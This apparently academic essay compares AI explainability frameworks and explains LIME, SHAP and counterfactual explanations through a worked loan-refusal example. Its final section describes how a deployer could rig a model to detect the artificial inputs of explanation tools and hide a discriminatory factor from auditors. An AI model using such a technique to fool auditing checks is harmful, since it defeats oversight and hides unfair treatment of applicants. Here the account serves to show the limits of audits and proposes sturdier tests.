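Singapore also has a checklist, the *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, which contains the EU rule on black boxes in nearly the same words. Its examples of substitutes for explanation are "accountability and transparent communication". The sentence no longer mentions traceability or auditability, though companies using the checklist still have to consider traceability under reproducibility. The checklist also omits the EU's condition that the system respect people's rights, though it has a separate chapter on fairness.

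In another respect the checklist is stricter than the EU rule, because companies should prefer models that can better explain their output. If they choose a less explainable one, they should document their reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. The compliance officer would therefore have had to record why the bank gave up its scorecard. However, companies can answer each item with "yes", "no" or "N/A", so the file may show only that they considered the matter.

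The checklist also repeats a weakness of the EU questionnaire. It describes explainability as making decisions understandable to "those directly using the system", which in the loan case means the loan officer. The chapter on transparency asks companies to tell the people affected which factors led to a decision, but the sample evidence is a message telling a shopper why they are seeing a product.

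### "Where feasible and useful"

The OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019 and last revised it on 3 May 2024. The Recommendation states that those who develop or run AI systems should provide plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful", so that the people affected can understand the output. It does not state what to do when this isn't feasible.

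This is a looser test than the EU experts' "not always possible". An explanation could be possible but too expensive to be feasible, or feasible but not useful, and the organisation that would have to provide it makes the first judgement on both. The OECD's rationale for the principle, on its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* page, lists several drawbacks of requiring explainability. It may make a system less accurate, because developers may have to cut the number of variables until people can follow them. It may also harm privacy or security, and the expense may fall hardest on small firms. The OECD uses these drawbacks to argue for flexibility in how organisations explain outcomes, but doesn't say how serious a drawback must be to excuse them from explaining at all.

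The next item in the principle is that people harmed by an output should get information that enables them to challenge it. This is harder to avoid because it isn't qualified by "where feasible and useful". Everything in the principle is subject to the context and the state of the art, but a bank that can't explain the 0.30 would still owe the applicant some information they could use. It might show them the data it held, so that they could spot a wrong salary or a debt they had paid off. That would help if the bank had the facts wrong, but not if the facts were right and the network had given them far too much weight.

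The 2024 revision also makes it hard to treat traceability as a substitute for explanation. The OECD expanded the text on traceability and moved it to the principle of accountability. According to the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* page, organisations should ensure traceability so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. This applies to both explainable and opaque systems, with allowances for context, so a bank can't compensate for a missing explanation by offering records it should have kept anyway.

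In *AI Transparency and Explainability*, Giardini and Fischer (2024) compared AI rules around the world and found that governments with the same concerns about opacity had chosen different requirements to deal with them. The principle behind these requirements is worded so openly that the differences are unsurprising.

### The frameworks compared

The Turing guidance is the only one of these frameworks that makes using a black box depend on being able to explain its outputs. UNESCO's text is stricter about what the applicant should receive but less clear about what happens if the bank can't provide it.

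| Framework | Duty to explain an output | Exception for opaque systems | Substitutes named | Link to rights | Performance trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO (2021) | Yes, if the effects are serious | None | None | Opacity can undermine a fair trial and an effective remedy | Mentions privacy, safety and security, but not accuracy |
| Turing Institute, Leslie (2019) | Yes, starting with single outputs | Black boxes only with tools that explain them well enough | None | Values drawn partly from human rights, but no separate condition | Real in some fields, avoidable in others |
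| Singapore, PDPC (2020) | Recommended | Where explanation "cannot practicably be achieved" | Repeatability; explaining the role of predictions | Fairness tests on attributes such as race and gender | Mentions feasibility and cost |
| Singapore, *AI Verify Testing Framework* | "To the extent possible", to those using the system | Black boxes, in nearly the EU's words | Accountability and communication | None in the rule on black boxes | Document it when choosing a less explainable model |
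| OECD (revised 2024) | "Where feasible and useful" | Implied by the same words | None | A separate principle on human rights | Accuracy, privacy, security and cost |

Only the EU framework both names substitutes for explanations and sets the condition that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The *AI Verify* checklist comes closest, but it leaves out the condition.

### How developers read the principles

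Some evidence on how developers apply such principles comes from Australia, where the government has eight voluntary ones. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, the national science agency, between February and April 2021. The median interview lasted 37 minutes. Each participant received a summary of the principles beforehand and picked the three or four most relevant to their work. The interviewers asked how these had come up and what the participants had done about them.

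Transparency and explainability came up in 18 of the 21 interviews with developers, second only to reliability and safety, which came up in 19. Contestability, the principle that people should be able to challenge an output, came up in 8, and human-centred values, which include respect for human rights, in only 3. Many of the projects had little direct effect on individuals, which probably explains some of these low numbers. Still, the lack of attention to rights is a little worrying for a rule like the EU's, which relies on somebody checking the system against fundamental rights.

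Most participants who discussed transparency talked about explaining decisions, and they often used "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably. They generally saw explainability as one factor in choosing a model. One said their team had sometimes picked an explainable model that performed slightly worse because the better model's reasoning would have been harder to convey. Another said a team might end up with a "possibly suboptimal" method for the same reason. Their clients sometimes had similar priorities. At the first stakeholder meeting for one project, nobody asked how accurate the algorithm's predictions were, but people wanted to see the risk profiles behind the scores.

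Some participants disagreed. One wanted explanations only until they had established how risky a system was, and said that once it worked most of the time, "I don't need explainability". Another thought transparency mattered only when something went wrong, and compared AI to air travel, which people rely on without knowing how aircraft work. Neither could have learned from the Australian principles, at least as summarised for participants, that their view was wrong for a particular system.

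The participants' examples of contestability mostly involved professionals. In one clinical project, staff could send patients for further review even if the system hadn't flagged them as high risk. Another participant, who worked on autonomous systems, described time-stamped logs that could be used to settle disputes about where a machine had collected data. Both are sensible safeguards, but neither would give a refused loan applicant a reason for the decision. One participant also doubted that people receiving a complicated output could evaluate or contest it, even with an explanation.

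These findings come from a single research agency, and the participants either volunteered or were suggested by earlier participants. The interviewers recorded what participants said about their work but didn't check the systems those participants had built. Commercial lenders, who face more pressure to cut losses, might well be less willing to give up accuracy. The interviews are better evidence of how developers interpret the principles than of how often they follow them.

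In a later paper, *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) catalogued ten tensions and other interactions between the qualities that such principles demand, including accuracy and explainability. They warn that developers may resolve these tensions haphazardly, by letting one principle override another instead of working out a trade-off. A framework that only lists principles makes this easy. Companies using the *AI Verify* checklist are at least asked to record why they chose a model harder to explain, and teams following Leslie's sequence weigh the risks before they use one.

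Opacity may trouble the people who have to pass on an output more than those who built the system. *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* reports that participants were apprehensive about trusting an AI application's decisions and worried about the consequences they would face if they gave a patient wrong information. The bank's loan officer is in a similar position, since they have to tell the applicant about an output of 0.30 that they can't explain.

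## Which decisions call for an explanation

Few people expect a lender to explain why its website showed them a particular advert, but most would expect it to explain a refused loan. The EU experts allowed for this difference by making the effort put into explanation depend on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. They contrasted shopping recommendations with parole decisions but gave no method for sorting the cases in between.

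*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that a principle requiring AI to be explicable is a mistake. The argument has three steps. First, the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Second, many uses of AI carry so little risk that nobody needs an explanation. Third, when people do need one, it helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that person could write those considerations into ordinary rules.

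### Decisions and decision-makers

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the action rather than on who or what performs it. If a child hits her brother, her parent can reasonably demand a reason, because she has hurt someone. If she suddenly starts dancing, nobody minds that she can't say why. It would be strange to conclude from the first case that children in general must be explicable. Similarly, a refused loan calls for reasons whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network refused it. Many AI principles apply only to decisions that "significantly affect" people, which Robbins takes as a concession that the decision is what matters. Any list of qualifying decisions would also apply to human decision-makers, so it would no longer be specifically about AI.

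This step is widely accepted. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose judging automated decisions by whether there are good reasons for them, and they present this as a way of doing what Robbins suggests. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) also holds that what matters is whether people can explain the final decision. This means that the applicant's claim to an explanation is no weaker when the bank replaces its scorecard with a network. That favours the auditor, who asked whether the bank could have explained the refusal by using another model.

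Robbins goes further than the EU rule, arguing that machine learning should not make any decision that needs an explanation, whatever records or audits accompany it. Automation is still allowed, but only with rules that people have written. Buijsman is less strict. An opaque system can support a serious decision if the person in charge can explain the decision without relying on the system's output. A network that picked out payslips that looked forged might be acceptable, because the loan officer could examine the payslip and give the forgery as the reason. A network that scored creditworthiness would not be, because its output is nearly the decision itself.

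Robbins also limits who should receive the explanation to the person using the system. Its purpose, on this account, is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. The user must be able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output. A loan officer could judge whether an applicant's ratio of debt to income was high enough to justify a refusal, but the applicant couldn't, so telling them that the ratio counted against them would be of little use.

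In a footnote, Robbins accepts that applicants may need explanations for a different purpose, to contest a wrong decision or find out what to change. But contesting decisions is the main reason the EU experts gave for wanting explanations. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, objects that control was never the only purpose, because the people a system judges also need grounds for trusting it. An explanation may not be enough for an applicant to evaluate the refusal, but they may still need one. If they learn that debt lowered their score, they can at least notice that the bank has counted a debt they paid off last year.

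### Who can show that the risk is low?

The argument that low-risk decisions need no explanation is most convincing for games. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, beat the world champion without explaining its moves, and this harmed nobody. The argument is nearly as convincing for fraud detection. When the software wrongly flags a purchase, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms it, which is a brief annoyance.

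Robbins's next example is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when the caller's voice suggests a cardiac arrest. Robbins cites an accuracy of 93%, against 73% for human operators, and says the software is about 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins claims it can't cause harm because, at worst, it misses a cardiac arrest and the outcome is the same as it would have been without the software.

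This is true only if operators listen as carefully with the software as they did before. Robbins mentions a colleague's concern that operators may start to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software flags one. If the two figures are the shares of cardiac arrests detected, and operators come to rely on the software completely, they would miss 7 of every 100 cardiac arrests instead of 27. But an attentive operator might have caught some of those 7, and the software would have made things worse for those people. False alarms could also do harm by sending an ambulance away from someone who needed it. The software would probably still be well worth using, because its benefits outweigh these risks.

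Over-reliance of this kind is a real problem. Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one. People can also rely on a system too little. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for a control group without the advice, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the system. Assessing the risk of using a system therefore requires testing it with the people who will use it, as well as measuring its accuracy.

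Robbins is probably right that emergency operators don't need an explanation of every alert, which they would hardly have time to read. But the case for going without explanations depends on evidence that somebody has to collect.

Robbins's example of software that classifies moles raises a similar problem. The software outperforms dermatologists, and when it labels a mole malignant, this only leads to a biopsy. But when it labels a mole benign, the patient may not get a biopsy, and a cancer may go untreated. Robbins also reports that the software works less well on dark skin, but argues that this has nothing to do with explicability because the software doesn't count skin colour as a reason for or against a diagnosis.

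Robbins is right about the remedy, because a test that compared results across skin tones would expose the problem and an explanation of one patient's result probably wouldn't. But the example undermines the claim of low risk, because a system that works well on average can still pose a serious risk to one group. The developer and the clinic can discover this and patients can't, so the developer and the clinic should have to show that the risk is low for each group before they use low risk as a reason not to explain. Robbins admits that proving a system carries no risk would be extremely difficult and that some standard would be needed, but doesn't propose one.

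### The catch

Robbins's third step concerns decisions that clearly need an explanation. Suppose researchers spend millions making an opaque loan model explainable. The model refuses one applicant because they are short and live in a district where most people have dark skin. It accepts another because their debts are low compared with their savings and their income is high compared with their rent. A loan officer would reject the first explanation and approve the second, but only because they already know that savings and rent are relevant and that height isn't. Robbins argues that the bank could therefore have programmed the relevant considerations directly and had no need for machine learning.

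Sometimes a model uses a consideration that nobody had thought of. Robbins imagines a diagnostic system that relies on a very specific eye colour. Doctors couldn't tell from the explanation whether this was a good reason, so they would have to test it. If the link were real, they could add it to their ordinary rules. The explanation would help medical research, but it couldn't justify the original diagnosis.

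Babic and colleagues reply that people can know all the acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only applicants' college grades and admission test scores, but not know which combination picks out the most talented students. Machine learning could still help find it. The bank may likewise know that debt and time in the job both matter, but not how many points to take off for each.

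This reply shows that machine learning isn't redundant, but it gives less support to black boxes. An algorithm could use the bank's past loans to learn the points for an interpretable scorecard. The bank would need a more complicated model only if the factors interacted. For instance, high debt might matter a lot in someone's first year in a job and hardly at all after ten years. Even then, the bank could add a line to the scorecard for that combination. A network has an advantage only when there are too many such combinations for anyone to list.

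Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, questions another assumption, that anyone who can judge reasons can also write them down as rules. People can tell whether a driver acted for good reasons, or whether someone identified a cat on the right basis, but they can't state rules that cover every case. Researchers turned to machine learning largely because such rules are hard to write. This is a better defence of explaining opaque models, though it suits driving and image recognition more than lending, where the bank already had usable written rules.

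The catch has another weakness. Spotting a bad reason takes less knowledge than listing all the good ones. The loan officer can reject height as a reason for refusing a loan without a complete theory of who should get one. An explanation could therefore help the officer filter out bad reasons, provided they appear in a form the officer recognises.

The catch does hold for the bank in one respect. If people can list the relevant considerations, and a scorecard based on them performs almost as well as a network, the bank has little reason to use the network and then try to explain it. Leslie's guidance for the UK public sector gives much the same advice for this kind of data.

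### Outputs that people can and can't check

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) divides AI outputs by whether anyone can verify them independently. If software labels a picture as containing a cat, a person can look. If it classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can confirm it. Moves in a game can be checked more loosely, because the game has a clear result. For example, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. People at first thought the move was strange or bad, but the rest of the game showed that it was excellent.

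Other outputs have no such check. In one group, which Robbins calls "ideals", a system looks for the best of something, such as the best candidate for a job. Even if the new employee does well, a rejected candidate might have done better. Robbins also puts loan decisions in this group.

Loans are a mixed case. A bank eventually finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but never whether those it refuses would have repaid. It therefore cannot check its refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to contest.

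According to Robbins, an explanation adds nothing of ethical value when someone can check the output, because the check already gives them control. But the check gives control only if someone carries it out in time. A clinic may biopsy moles that the system classifies as malignant but not those it classifies as benign, so the biopsies don't protect patients in the second group.

Robbins accepts that people would need an explanation when an output can't be checked, but doubts that post hoc methods can provide one. A model might use a combination of address, name and other details that stands in for race, and people might not recognise it as a proxy. Robbins compares a post hoc explanation to an outside committee guessing why a hiring committee chose someone, without being allowed to speak to it. Such guesses may suggest hypotheses for researchers to test, but Robbins thinks they can't make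 a decision ethically acceptable. Robbins's advice, as in 2019, is to avoid black boxes where people need to understand the decision. Post hoc methods vary in how faithfully they describe a model, so this pessimism is more justified for some than for others.

Generative systems, which produce text, images or video, are the other group whose outputs can't be verified. Robbins argues that there is no correct version to compare a text with, and that a text succeeds if it serves its purpose. People can and should check its factual claims, but this isn't the same as verifying the text. On this view, the reasons a system wrote a particular sentence usually don't matter.

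That is sensible for a poem or a product description, but it depends on how people use the text. Suppose the bank asks a language model to assess an application. The model writes that the applicant owes 20,000 euros, has been in their job for four months and is a poor risk. The officer can check the first two claims against the file. "Poor risk" is the same kind of judgement as the 0.30, and if the bank refuses the loan because of it, the applicant has the same claim to an explanation. This follows from Robbins's own starting point that the need for an explanation comes from the decision.

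### Is explicability a principle or a means?

It is disputed whether explicability is a principle in its own right or only a means to the four principles from medical ethics. The answer also affects whether substitutes for an explanation are good enough.

Ursin (2021) and two colleagues tested the idea of explicability as a fifth principle against seven white papers and statements on AI, published by radiology associations between 2018 and 2020. All seven called for explicability partly because AI systems are opaque. Their other reasons varied, and included avoiding harm, justifying medical judgements and building trust. Ursin and colleagues conclude that the existing principles already cover these demands, and that explicability is therefore only an additional safety protocol within medicine. Non-maleficence already requires doctors to avoid harm, and autonomy requires informed consent.

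A safety protocol can still be very strict. In one of the seven papers, French radiologists wrote that doctors must not use an algorithm, even for a second opinion, if they can't explain its result to the patient. This rule would probably exclude the mole software that Robbins would allow.

Cortese and colleagues reached a similar view in 2022. They think explainability is desirable in several situations, but describe it as a requirement for applying ethical principles, or a demand that follows from them, rather than a principle in its own right.

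Defenders of the fifth principle answer that this standard is too strict. In one tradition of medical ethics, principles occupy a middle level between general moral theories and rules for particular cases, and they are justified because people with different theories can accept them. Explicability could qualify for the same reason. Someone who cares most about consequences and someone who cares most about duties can agree that it is reckless for professionals to rely on tools they know they can't understand. A principle can also be about other principles. An earlier proposal, the "mutuality principle", requires doctors to prevent conflicts between the original four.

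The defenders have more trouble with the objection that doctors often can't explain their own hunches, so the principle seems either to condemn much of ordinary medicine or to hold AI to a double standard. They reply that other people can often explain a doctor's judgement from the training and professional norms behind it, which isn't possible for a network. This is only partly convincing, because professional norms may explain what doctors generally do but not why one doctor sent one patient home. Such an explanation is closer to the bank's leaflet than to an account of the 0.30.

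Cheon proposes a middle position in which explicability is a prima facie duty, one that is binding unless something more important outweighs it. The duty applies in morally significant situations, especially where a system assesses someone's abilities or character in a way that affects their life. Developers, the organisations that commission systems and regulators share the duty, and they owe explanations to the people who make decisions and the people who receive them.

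Cheon gives four considerations that might outweigh the duty to explain, though they aren't equally persuasive. Greater accuracy in medical diagnosis could be one, since errors can be very harmful. Urgency usually justifies only a delay, because someone can still explain the decision afterward. Privacy can limit what an employer reveals about a job applicant, but it rarely prevents the employer from telling applicants about their own results. Cheon also suggests that full transparency can undermine fairness, because simple models may rely on factors that stand in for race or gender. But opaque models can do this too, and it is harder to detect when they do. Cheon adds that any trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it, and the bank could hardly claim that an applicant had accepted it without being asked.

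*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024), a systematic review of arguments about systems that support medical decisions, found no clear agreement on whether explainability is a requirement. Even if explanations are only a means, the refused loan applicant needs one to contest the decision, and fairness requires that they be able to contest it. The disagreement matters more when the bank offers a substitute for an explanation. If explicability is only a means, the bank has to show that the substitute achieves the same ends. On Cheon's view, it also has to show what outweighs the duty to explain. Cheon's view fits the EU rule better, because the experts made explanation the default and substitutes the exception.

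### Four questions to ask about a decision

Severity matters, but it isn't enough to decide whether people should get an explanation. A missed cancer is worse than a refused loan, but a biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous, while nothing can settle whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An organisation could ask four questions:

1. How much harm could a wrong output do to the person it affects worst? The answer should come from tests on the relevant groups and with the staff who will use the system.
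2. Could someone reverse the decision quickly and restore what the person lost?
3. Will someone check the output independently before it does any harm, whether it is positive or negative?
4. Would the person need to know the reasons in order to challenge the decision or get a better result next time?

The last question depends on what people are likely to dispute. People need only see their file to correct a wrong salary, but, as Buijsman points out, they can't argue against reasoning they haven't seen.

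If the possible harm is small, the organisation doesn't have to explain an AI system's output to anyone. If the harm is serious, a dependable check or a quick reversal may still be enough, as when a customer unlocks their card by confirming a purchase. When neither is available and the person needs reasons to contest the decision, the organisation should explain the output. In that case, it would need a very strong justification for using a model whose outputs it can't explain.

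| | Refused loan | Refused parole | Shopping recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious: the applicant may lose a house | Very serious: more time in prison | Slight: an unsuitable product |
| Reversibility | Partial: the bank can reconsider, but the house may be gone | None for the time already served | Easy: the shopper ignores it |
| Independent check | None: the applicant can't show they would have repaid | None: the prisoner can't show they would have stayed out of trouble | The shopper can judge the product |
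| Need to contest | High | High | Almost none |
| Output explanation | Owed | Owed, with very little room for exceptions | Not owed |

A single system can make some decisions that call for an explanation and others that don't. An applicant who gets a loan has little to contest, so a bank has a better case for letting an opaque network approve loans than for letting it refuse them. The bank could send every application the network doesn't approve to a loan officer, who would decide on grounds they could explain. This would work only if the officer reconsidered the application rather than just finding reasons to agree with the network.

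The same danger is greater with parole. A board might refuse parole because of a high risk score, then write a page of respectable reasons that had little to do with its decision. The prisoner could contest those reasons, but not the score that kept them in prison. If the score is likely to influence the board, the prisoner needs an explanation of the score as well as the board's reasons.

A shopping site can normally leave its recommendations unexplained. But if it used the same software to decide which customers see job adverts, some people might miss jobs they would have applied for and never know there was anything to contest. The site would have to ask the four questions again for this new use.

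## Explaining a single output and where the methods fail

The bank owes the refused applicant an explanation, but it might take the compliance officer's view and reply that nobody can give one. Whether that is true depends on the kind of model and on what counts as an explanation. For models that work from an ordinary application form, researchers published three methods in 2016 and 2017 that don't require anyone to understand the network's weights. The bank only has to put applications into the model and read the scores.

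Suppose its staff run the application four times and change only the debt and the time in the job.

| | Long time in the job | Short time in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| High debt | 0.45 | 0.30 |

On its own, high debt lowers an applicant's score by 0.15, and a short time in a job lowers it by 0.05. Together they lower it by 0.30, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects. Neither factor alone accounts for the extra 0.10, and much of the difficulty in explaining the score comes from deciding how to attribute it.

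### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A network may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but a simple formula, called a local surrogate model, may imitate it well enough for inputs similar to the one being explained.

LIME needs the application, a network it can query, a measure of how similar two applications are, and a limit on how many factors the explanation may mention. It then works as follows:

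1. Describe the application as a list of features that are present, such as high debt and a short job.
2. Remove some of these at random to make a large number of variants, and get the network's score for each.
3. Give more weight to the variants that are closest to the real application.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that reproduces those scores as closely as possible.

The output is one number per factor. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

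L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, πₓ is the closeness to application x, L is the error g makes in imitating f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the usual version, L is the sum over all the variants of closeness × (network's score − formula's score)².

In the loan case, if all four versions count equally, the best formula starts at 0.625 and subtracts 0.20 for high debt and 0.10 for a short job. This gives the applicant 0.325, slightly more than the real 0.30. If the version with neither factor counts for almost nothing because it is the least similar, the formula starts at 0.70 and subtracts 0.25 and 0.15 instead. This gives the applicant the correct score of 0.30, but it gives 0.70 to someone with neither factor, whose real score is 0.60.

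Both answers are calculated correctly. The bank could tell the applicant that debt counted against them by 0.20 or by 0.25, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with them.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will be faithful if the network behaves too irregularly even close to the application. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result. The bank could easily do this, and doing it would partly fill a gap in Leslie's guidance, which doesn't require anyone to measure faithfulness.

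LIME can be very good at exposing a model's bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

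### SHAP: sharing out the difference

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a method from game theory to divide the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score among the factors. Babic and colleagues illustrate the method with two friends who share a taxi and split the fare by what each adds to it, averaged over who calls the taxi first.

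Take the typical applicant's 0.60 as the baseline, and assume that this person has neither risk factor. There are two orders in which to add them:

| Order | Effect of high debt | Effect of short job |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.60 to 0.45, or −0.15 | 0.45 to 0.30, or −0.15 |
| Job first | 0.55 to 0.30, or −0.25 | 0.60 to 0.55, or −0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.30, exactly the difference between this applicant and the typical one. The method splits the extra 0.10 from the combination equally.

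With M factors, the general formula for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ ( s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ) × ( f(S with i) − f(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, s is the number of factors in S, and f(S) is the score when only those factors are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. Two factors require four scores, but thirty require more than a billion, so SHAP usually relies on approximations.

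Lundberg and Lee justify this method with three properties. The contributions must add up to the real score, an absent factor must get nothing, and a factor's contribution must not fall if the network changes so that the factor matters at least as much in every combination. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three, among explanations that add up one contribution per factor. So any other method of this kind must sometimes violate one of these properties, as LIME did above when its formula gave the applicant 0.325.

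The proof doesn't determine which baseline the bank should use, though. Compared with someone who also has a short job but has low debt, the applicant scores 0.25 lower, and all of that difference is due to debt and none to the job.

Removing a factor is also a problem. Most networks can't score an application with a blank in it, so SHAP fills the blank with values from other applicants and averages the results. A common shortcut assumes that the factors are independent, which can produce a 22-year-old with twenty years in the same job. The network's score for this impossible person then becomes part of the explanation.

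### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. The PDPC gives an explanation of this kind in its example of an applicant who would have been approved with 15% less debt.

The method takes an application x, the network f and a target score y′, and searches for the changed application x′ that minimises

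λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the new score is near the target, and the second is small when the new application is near the old one. The search keeps raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. The output is the changed application, or several changed applications if the search is run from different starting points.

The result depends on d, the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search mostly changed race, recorded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.9 or −0.3. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that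 normally stops at 4.

As a better starting point, they suggest adding up the absolute changes and dividing each by how much that factor typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor k, the median distance of its values from their median. This measure tends to produce explanations that change only a few factors, which makes them easier to understand and act on.

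The loan case needs no such search because it has so few alternatives. With low debt, the applicant would have scored 0.55 and got the loan. With a longer time in the job but the same debt, they would have scored 0.45 and still been refused. So the bank can tell them that their debt made the difference and that waiting a few years in the same job wouldn't have been enough.

The bank can check this claim by running the changed application, which is a major advantage over LIME and SHAP. If the score is 0.55, the claim is true of this network, however opaque the network is. The claim may stop being true if the bank retrains the network before the applicant pays off the debt.

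A single counterfactual may also mention only something the applicant can't change, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several. They also warn against using counterfactuals to clear a model of discrimination. If the smallest change that alters the result includes the applicant's race, then race affected the network's decision about them. But race may still have mattered even if the explanation mentions only debt.

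### Three questions about one refusal

The three methods answer different questions, even though all of them use the same four scores.

| Method | What it answers | Answer for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | How does the score respond to each factor near this application? | Debt −0.20 to −0.25, short job −0.10 to −0.15, depending on the settings |
| SHAP | How did the factors contribute to the gap from a typical applicant? | Debt −0.20, short job −0.10 |
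| Counterfactual | What would have got the loan? | Low debt would (0.55); a long time in the job alone wouldn't (0.45) |

In this example, the network refuses every applicant with high debt and accepts every applicant without it, so the short job made no difference to the decision. It did account for a third of the low score, and an applicant who received only the SHAP figures might reasonably conclude that it was also a third of the reason for the refusal.

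No one can tell this from the SHAP figures. Suppose another bank's network gives a score of 0.60 with neither factor, 0.35 with high debt only, 0.45 with a short job only and 0.30 with both. The Shapley values are again −0.20 and −0.10. But here either factor is enough for a refusal, so an applicant who paid off the debt would score 0.45 and be refused again. Applicants at the two banks could therefore receive identical explanations but need opposite advice on whether paying off the debt would be enough.

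The problem extends beyond this invented example. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in 2024 that, for reasonably rich types of model, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model would respond to a change. So a lender who wants to tell applicants what to change should test the changes directly.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simplified models like LIME's to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows the limits can use such a model safely, but a member of the public who thinks it describes how the system works may be misled. They also argue that people who ask why something happened usually want a contrast, such as why they were refused rather than accepted. On this view, a loan officer might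 make good use of SHAP, while the applicant would usually do better with a counterfactual.

### When the explanations disagree

Professionals who use these methods often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

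The interviewees cared about which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the result up or down. They didn't much mind if the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top k factors that two explanations have in common. If one explanation's top three factors are debt, job and income and the other's are debt, age and address, the agreement is one third.

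They then compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across different types of model and data. In a separate survey, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

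Some of this disagreement is harmless, because methods that measure different things should give different results. Disagreement also doesn't prove that any particular explanation is wrong. But bankruptcy can hardly count both for and against a refusal in the same sense. A bank that can choose between conflicting explanations may also choose the one easiest to defend.

A single method can also give different explanations of the same output. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to the randomness in its sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this, identifying the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that people shouldn't overlook. A form with thirty yes-or-no entries has over a billion possible combinations, of which LIME might try 5,000, and a second run would try a different 5,000. If one run ranks debt as the most important factor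 and the next ranks address first, the bank doesn't have an explanation it can give to anyone. Repeating the run takes little computation, so there is little reason not to check.

Even a stable explanation applies only to the person who received it. Babic and colleagues note that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere, so the figures for one applicant won't hold for another. In the loan case, someone with the same debt but a long time in the job would have a Shapley value of −0.15 for debt, not −0.20. If these two applicants compared letters, they might suspect the bank of treating them unequally, although both letters would be accurate. Babic and colleagues also object more broadly that such explanations are only rationalisations.

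### Hiding a forbidden factor

All of this assumes the bank is trying to be honest. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that someone can design a model that makes both LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations.

LIME and SHAP can be deceived because many of the artificial applications they create look unlike any real person's, such as one from a 22-year-old with twenty years in the job. A second model can be trained to detect these applications. A bank that refuses people because of their race could use such a detector to send the artificial applications to a harmless model, which scores them on debt alone, and the real ones to its discriminatory model. Because LIME and SHAP rely mainly on the artificial applications, they would attribute a refusal to debt. Slack and colleagues built systems like this with real data on crime and credit.

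A bank would have to do this deliberately, at serious legal risk, and it may not be common. But because it is possible, an explanation from LIME or SHAP can't prove that a model is free of discrimination when the company being examined controls the model. Realistic tests are much harder to evade. An examiner could run the PDPC's counterfactual fairness test on real applications, or compare the results of real applicants who differ in race but are otherwise similar. The detector would have little to distinguish either test from ordinary use.

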